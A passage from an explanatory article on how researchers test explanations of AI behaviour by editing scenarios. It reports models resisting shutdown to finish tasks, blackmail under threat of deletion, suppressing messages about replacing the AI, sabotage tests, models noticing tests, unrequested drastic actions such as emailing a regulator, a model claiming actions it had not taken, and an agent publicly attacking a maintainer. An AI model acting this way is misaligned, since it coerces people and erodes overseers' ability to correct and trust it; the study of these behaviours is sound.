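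The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because both groups found that resistance depends heavily on how the instruction is phrased. In Google DeepMind's version of the scenario, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than Google DeepMind's own wording. But Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input that developers use for general rules. This is some evidence against the view that models only need to know which instruction takes priority, since developers usually intend the system prompt to outrank what a user writes.

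It is true that Gemini would have complied if the instructions had clearly ranked shutdown above the maths problems. Whether this explains why it resisted is another matter. Suppose an engineer ordered the warehouse robot to keep working whatever its sensors showed. It would keep working, and she would learn nothing about whether the lamp or the battery had previously sent it to the dock. An instruction that overrides every motive can't distinguish between them. The clarified prompt gives the model a different task, in which at least three motives for the original resistance all predict compliance:

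- The model was unsure which instruction the user cared about more.
- It knew that the user wanted it to allow the shutdown, but put finishing the task first.
- It preferred to survive, but less strongly than it preferred to obey clear instructions.

We learn more by changing the facts and leaving the instructions alone. When the shutdown came after the maths problems, the model always complied, so the unfinished task was an important part of its reason for resisting. A strong preference for survival would have produced some resistance there too, but a weak one might not have. The test with a replacement model couldn't reveal a weak preference either, because the team added the threat of replacement only to the clearest instructions, with which the model already complied every time. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance could have shown an effect.

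The model's reasoning supports the first two explanations. When it failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote that it had to complete its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge.

A commenter on the post objected that the model might have recognised that avoiding shutdown is useful for many goals but considered this less important than explicit instructions. Developers can forbid each such behaviour once they know about it, but they can't anticipate every case. One of the researchers replied that reasoning like "a shutdown would stop me from finishing this task" is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that only the general tendency would be new evidence of danger. The commenter answered that the task-based reasoning was the concern, since it applies to almost any task.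 They agree about what the model would have done in the edited scenarios but disagree about whether resisting shutdown to finish a task is an innocent motive.

### Removing a nudge

Some edits avoid the problem of overriding instructions because they remove part of the prompt. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which models threatened with deletion could resort to blackmail. The original prompt told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing this instruction reduced blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% of runs to 18%.

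So the instruction caused much of the blackmail, but we can't tell from this how it did so. It may have given the model a concern it didn't otherwise have, or drawn its attention to a threat it would have cared about anyway. Keeping the instruction and removing the threat of deletion would help distinguish the two. The remaining 18% also needs an explanation.

Removing an element from a scenario can also reduce misbehaviour for a statistical reason. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Propensity Inference* that researchers often see no misbehaviour in their first version of a scenario and adjust it until some appears. Removing any element is then likely to reduce misbehaviour, because the researchers selected the exact combination that happened to produce it. Järviniemi and colleagues call conclusions drawn from such a fall *circular analysis*. A useful control would be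 to remove or reword something irrelevant of about the same length.

### Varying many factors at once

Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in their own study of 23 models and 11 scenarios. In one scenario, an AI assistant sorts workplace messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI. While adjusting the scenarios to produce misbehaviour, they tested each change on randomly chosen versions and models. They then varied twelve factors independently and collected 628,653 samples.

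Six of the factors were *strategic*, meaning that they affect whether misbehaviour would serve a goal. They included a conflict between the AI's goals and people's, a threat to the AI, and whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything. The other six, such as the date and the amount of irrelevant text, were not. If *P* is the probability of misbehaviour, the statistical model is

log( *P* / (1 − *P*) ) = *b* + *c*₁(*F*₁) + … + *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂)

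where *F*₁ to *F*₁₂ are the factors, each *c* is the effect of one factor, and *b* sets the baseline for a given model and scenario. The quantity *P*/(1 − *P*) is the odds. Measuring effects in odds treats a rise from 1% to 2% as about equal to one from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds. In percentage points, the first would look negligible.

Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal shares of the behaviour. The strategic share was between 30% and 70% for most models and did not clearly change with capability. Giving the AI a goal, or a goal that conflicted with people's, was among the strongest influences. When these two factors had a clear effect, they increased misbehaviour in 92% of cases. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had little effect, which is some evidence that the models were not acting mainly to bring about the consequences. However,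 the researchers often stated this factor less prominently than the others, and they don't know what the models believed about it.

Even a large and consistent effect doesn't establish a bad motive. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models almost always sent it unless their goals conflicted with the user's. In the transcripts, the models often asked the user for clarification first, which may have been a sensible response to the conflict.

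The formula also assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. In the funding email, moving the company to Sweden divided the odds of disclosure by about 1.3 in the original scenario, by 1.5 after the ethical and legal edits, and by 7.6 after the sentence about concealment was also removed. An average of these numbers would hide that the country mattered mainly when the other reasons were absent. Large experiments like this one show which factors generally matter, but explaining a particular action still requires testing combinations of factors in that scenario.

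### Whether the model knows it is in a test

All these edits start from an invented scenario, and their results may not apply elsewhere if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. Singh and colleagues distinguish *simulation awareness*, where the model notices that the situation seems artificial, from *evaluation awareness*, where it works out what the test is measuring and adjusts its behaviour to get a particular result. Only evaluation awareness gives the model a clear way to manipulate the outcome.

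Kimi K2.5 sometimes remarked that the funding email might be a test, but it disclosed the surveillance about as often in those runs as in others. Singh and colleagues take these remarks only as a sign of simulation awareness. The similar rates are reassuring, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. A stronger check would be to edit the cues that make the scenario look artificial and see whether the action changes.

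Adjusting to a test can also make a model behave worse. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models usually acted more safely when they recognised a test, but sometimes misbehaved because they concluded that it was testing their ability to deceive and that they should pass. Edits made for other reasons can also affect whether a model suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that adding a goal conflict made recent Claude models somewhat more likely to mention being tested, so a change in behaviour after such an edit may be partly due to the model suspecting a test.

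In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish suspicion that comes from the task a model receives from suspicion that comes from how realistic its surroundings are. At the UK government's AI Security Institute, they tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in an AI company. They used Petri, a tool in which a second language model plays the user and invents the results of the agent's actions. To make the test more realistic, they imitated the instructions and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

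Souly and colleagues first ran ordinary coding tasks from the institute's own work through this simulation. Models had to pick which of two transcripts came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the simulated surroundings were fairly convincing. But models still tended to recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, which suggests that the tasks themselves made them suspicious. Souly and colleagues note that this need not invalidate a test, because an agent that receives the same tasks in real use will be suspicious there too.

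Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. They warn that a model might sabotage research only when confident that nobody will notice, which their scenarios could have missed. In later tests of more recent models, including Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI again found no unprompted sabotage.

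### Realism and provocation

*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated scenarios that gave them an incentive for sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, often because they were too eager to play a role or reach a goal. Making the scenarios more realistic and removing nudges towards misbehaviour tended to reduce sabotage almost to zero. In one scenario, a model summarises a budget spreadsheet that recommends replacing the model. In automated prompt edits, removing a single sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%.

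These results suggest that much of the measured sabotage depended on how the researchers wrote the scenarios. But making a scenario more realistic is different from making it less provocative. Companies do replace their models, so a scenario can mention replacement and still be realistic. The sabotage was probably an artifact of the staging if it disappears when researchers make the test more lifelike but keep the same threat and opportunity. If it disappears when they remove the threat, the model may have been responding to that threat.

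Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues changed the realism more directly in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (September 2026). They had the language model that runs a Petri test draft several versions of each step. A copy of the model under test then criticised the drafts and chose the one that looked most like real use. To measure realism, they asked the tested model to compare each test transcript with a real one and counted how often it judged the test more realistic. A perfect imitation would score about 50%.

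| Model under test | Original tests | Revised tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The models could still usually tell they were being tested. When the tests were made more realistic, scores for concerning behaviour rose for the two Claude models and Gemini and fell only for GPT-5.5. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did so when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to ignore them and no person to turn to. The revised tests never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns within the organisation instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, refused openly harmful requests in the original tests but went along with harm that was part of routine work. Claude Opus 4.8 more often claimed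 to have taken actions it had not taken.

The revisions also made the tests drift from their original instructions, especially for GPT-5.5. The drift does not account for the gain in realism, which persisted in tests that stayed close to those instructions. But it does mean that the revisions changed more than realism, so an investigator can't attribute all of the difference in behaviour to realism.

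### Contrived situations that can occur

The usual objection to provocative scenarios is that few agents will ever encounter them. In the discussion of *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, one reader asked how much of the sabotage came from particular trigger phrases. The reply was that a model too sensitive to such phrases is in effect misaligned, because people will not manage to avoid them all.

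Real events can also resemble contrived ones. Anthropic (2026) describes an incident in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs, rejected a change proposed by an autonomous agent built with the software OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. If a researcher had written this scenario for a test, critics might well have called it far-fetched. The incident shows that an agent can try to coerce someone who obstructs it even when no researcher has arranged the conflict, but it doesn't show that agents will behave in real use as they do in the blackmail tests.

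How much a rare scenario matters depends on how often it occurs and what the agent does in it. Suppose an agent performs a million tasks a day, and one in 100,000 involves a threat like the one in Hopman and colleagues' experiment. If the agent responds with blackmail 86% of the time, there will be eight or nine cases a day, and at 18% there will be about two. Researchers can estimate the rate of blackmail by editing scenarios, but they need records of real use to estimate how often such threats occur.

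## Testing whether the finished explanation predicts behaviour

An investigator's results cover only the cases she tried, whether she edited a scenario, a sensor reading or an activation. Anyone who relies on her explanation will apply it to other cases. The explanation therefore needs to include a claim about when the action changes, and she needs to test that claim on new cases.

### One state, many generalisations

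White and Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, imagine a Mr Jones whose bank refuses him a loan on an income of $32,000 but would have approved it at $35,000. The bank's model might ignore his salary until it reaches exactly $35,000, or $34,000 might be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. The counterfactual is true either way, so he can't learn from it how the model uses his salary or how salary interacts with other inputs. They add that a physicist would look for the governing equation rather than just list such cases.

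White and Garcez take their standard from the philosopher James Woodward. On his account, an explanation of why *Y* has the value *y* combines a statement that *X* has the value *x* with a generalisation relating changes in *X* to changes in *Y*. Both must be at least roughly true, and the generalisation must correctly give a value of *Y* other than *y* for at least one intervention on *X*.

Mentioning intervention excludes generalisations that are true but irrelevant. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, but the pills are not the reason. "The robot docks whenever its lamp is on" has the same fault if the warehouse robot follows the battery policy. This generalisation fits every trip in the logs but fails once someone switches the lamp by hand.

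A generalisation can explain something without holding everywhere. Woodward, in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a generalisation *invariant* if it would still hold under a relevant class of changes, and invariance comes in degrees. For example, "The robot docks below 20%" might still hold after a bulb breaks but not after the policy is retrained.

Suppose the explanation is only that the robot, which docked at (15, on), would have carried on at (20, off). The lamp, battery, "either" and double-check policies all fit this explanation. Even if we knew that only the battery mattered, the cut-off could be anywhere from 16 to 20. We can determine the cut-off from the logs, but not which policy the robot follows.

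### Whether counterfactuals give causal understanding

Baron (2023) argues in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* that counterfactuals of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed always provide some causal information, even though they were not meant to describe a model's inner logic. If changing a group of inputs while holding the others fixed changes the output, that group is a cause in Woodward's sense.

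Counterfactual explanations are not guaranteed to reveal every cause, because a search for the nearest state can miss an input that changes the output only at a more extreme value. Baron imagines a dishonest bank that chooses a distance measure that treats any change of race as larger than a change in another input. Race would then never appear in an explanation, even if it had affected the decision.

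Baron's positive claim is also weaker than it sounds. For a robot with the battery policy, moving from (15, on) to (20, off) changes the action, so Baron's definition counts battery and lamp together as a cause. This makes the lamp "part of a cause", although the policy ignores it. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause would exclude the lamp, because it requires that a cause contain nothing superfluous.

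Baron proposes giving users two lists, one of all the causes and one of changes they could realistically make. It is unclear whether anyone could compute the full list of causes for a large model. Another philosopher, Stefan Buijsman, would replace counterfactuals altogether with generalisations.

White and Garcez's method, CLEAR, fits an equation to the model's outputs around the case in question and reports the equation's error. In one example, a network gives a person a 0.26 probability of earning over $50,000. If the person were married, the network's output would be 0.57, while the equation predicts 0.61, an error of 0.04. White and Garcez concede that an accurate equation may be too complex for a bank customer to understand. The reported error is still useful then, because it shows how well the equation predicts the network's output in a case that did not occur.

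### Predicting the effect of an edit

Researchers apply the same idea to explanations in words. An explanation has *counterfactual simulatability* if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that produces test cases for this in four steps:

1. Collect 30 responses from a language model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations.
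2. Have a second model flag unexpected behaviour and write a yes-or-no question that identifies it in a response.
3. Have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have an independent judge, also a language model, score how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the true range is 2 to 11. The experiments renamed the two parameters without changing what the function does.

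| Parameter names | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| a, b | 3% |
| a, min | 17% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| upper, lower | 57% |

Changing the names to "a" and "b" almost eliminates the error, but this result alone could mean that the model is misled by "max", by "min", or by any descriptive name. The other edits are evidence against all three explanations and suggest that the model errs when the two names together imply the limits of a range. Removing the surrounding code made little difference (93%), and adding a comment that explained what the parameters do reduced the error only to 73%.

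Karvonen and colleagues still don't treat such explanations as ground truth, since many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They used only the measured effects of the edits to test three tools that read a model's activations. An *activation oracle* answers questions about activations, a *natural-language autoencoder* describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists the features active in them.

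A predictor model read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The actual change was always either at least 50 points or at most 15. The table shows the AUROC for 1,294 predictions about Gemma. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
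|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output made the causal link explicit in only 0.6% of cases. Sometimes a tool's output was misleading. In one case, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", although the user had named no channel, because "xqc" was the default setting of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

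The researchers acknowledge that the result has limits. They excluded activation patching and similar methods because intervening on the model comes close to running the experiment itself. Nobody knows the best achievable score, since some effects may be unpredictable without trying the edit. Anyone who can run the model can test the edit directly, so the study is a stand-in for harder cases where no clean edit exists, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected a model's choice.

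In a blog post with the same title, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) add that most of the behaviours they tested are simpler than those Anthropic uses these tools to study. They think the tools may still be valuable for the more complex behaviours, but that causal claims based on the tools are only suggestive. A forum version of the post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, includes one researcher's view that the test was fair but did not cover the uses where the tools seem most promising. These include cases where a realistic scenario would be very hard to build, such as one that gives a model the opportunity to kill someone.

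### Asking the model itself

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially on new cases, including some from a different source of prompts. In one test, a user describes a personal conflict and gives an opinion on who was at fault, and the model must predict whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B always answered no before training, and afterwards it still answered yes in only 11% of cases where the opinion had mattered.

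A different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so these gains don't show that the models can observe their own workings. Training the models to write full explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

In an earlier study, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave seven models simple prediction tasks, such as whether someone of a given age and education earns over $50,000. They collected each model's answer for every possible combination of inputs, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. They then asked the model for a counterfactual, a version of a case altered so that it would have answered differently.

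The models usually succeeded, but they made larger changes than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest values allowed for every feature 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little. In the income task, the share of edits that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found a smallest sufficient change only 15% of the time. For a robot with the battery policy, an overly large change would be (100, off), which works but reveals little, and an overly small one would be (16, on), where the robot would still dock.

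Difficulty measuring distance can't fully explain the failures, since o3 picked the closest of four cases every time in a separate test. One model never tried to predict its own answer in 30 samples of its reasoning, and telling it to do so barely helped. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. Such a counterfactual is easy to check by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation.

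### Which test cases are fair

A more favourable result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to explain their answers to questions about health, business and ethics, then had five other models predict their answers to similar questions with and without the explanation. They measured the benefit by the *normalised simulatability gain*:

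NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, which cut errors by about 35%. The reduction in errors was between 11% and 37% for all 18 models.

Subtracting the predictor's accuracy without the explanation is essential, because it may already guess well from the original answer. Comparing the explanation with one from another source is also useful. When the researchers substituted explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer, the average gains for the model families fell only from 30–36% to 28–33%. They take the difference as evidence of self-knowledge, but most of the gain evidently didn't depend on self-knowledge.

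The choice of test cases matters as much as the score. The same researchers identify three common faults:

- Changing one thing at a time can miss interactions, as with the change of country in the funding-email study.
- Random or careless edits can produce irrelevant or incoherent cases.
- Distant cases can test the predictor's knowledge of something else. If a model says that a hummingbird outweighs a pea because it compared their weights, we can't predict its answer about a pea and a dollar bill without knowing what it thinks a dollar bill weighs.

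They therefore used real records that differ from the original in at most two features. This keeps the cases realistic, but it can't separate features that always occur together. For a robot with the battery policy, four explanations would score as follows:

| Explanation: the robot docks if | 101 ordinary states | All 202 states | 20 states with a low battery and dark lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| the battery is below 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
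| the battery is below 20 and the lamp is on | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| the battery is below 20 or the lamp is on | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| the lamp is on | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Testing on all states distinguishes the explanations, but the second explanation's score of 90% doesn't show that it is always wrong when the bulb fails and the battery is low. An investigator should therefore report results for ordinary states, likely faults and unreachable states separately. She should also test on cases that weren't used to find the explanation, including some in which the action changes and some in which it doesn't.

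Averages can hide failures in realistic cases too. In the study of 18 models, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was that it preferred not to intervene, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed. The average gain on such moral dilemmas was only 6%, and for Gemma 3 12B it was −30%, meaning its explanations made predictions worse.

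Some prediction errors come from randomness in the model rather than from a bad explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore warns against judging explanations of language models by single runs. If an agent docks in 60% of runs, an explanation should predict that rate, and testing the prediction requires many runs.

### What to report

A user can judge an explanation only if she knows how the explainer chose and tested the states behind it. Suppose an engineer concludes that the robot docked because its battery was below 20 and that the lamp made no difference. With invented results, her report might contain the following:

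| Item | Entry for the robot |
|---|---|
| Question | Why did the robot dock yesterday at a battery level of 15 instead of continuing to work? |
| Variables | The battery and lamp readings that the policy receives. |
| What else changes | Nothing. Each test sets the two readings directly and keeps position, load and time of day as they were. |
| Realism required | Any well-formed pair of readings. Neither (15, off) nor (20, on) occurs in the training data or in a year of logs. |
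| Checks | The real policy docks at (15, off) and keeps working at (20, on). Unscrewing the bulb and editing the lamp reading lead to the same action. An unfamiliar load reading at (60, off) doesn't make the robot dock. |
| Range tested | All 202 pairs of readings in one aisle with a 10 kg load. A colleague who knew only the explanation then predicted 20 new cases in other aisles and with other loads. She was right about 19, but with a 60 kg load the robot docked at 24. |

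A manager who plans to use the robot for heavy loads can see from the last entry that the 20% rule may not hold for those loads. If an agent acts partly at random, the engineer should also give the number of runs and how often each action occurred. If the agent uses a language model, she should name the version, because an update could change the policy.
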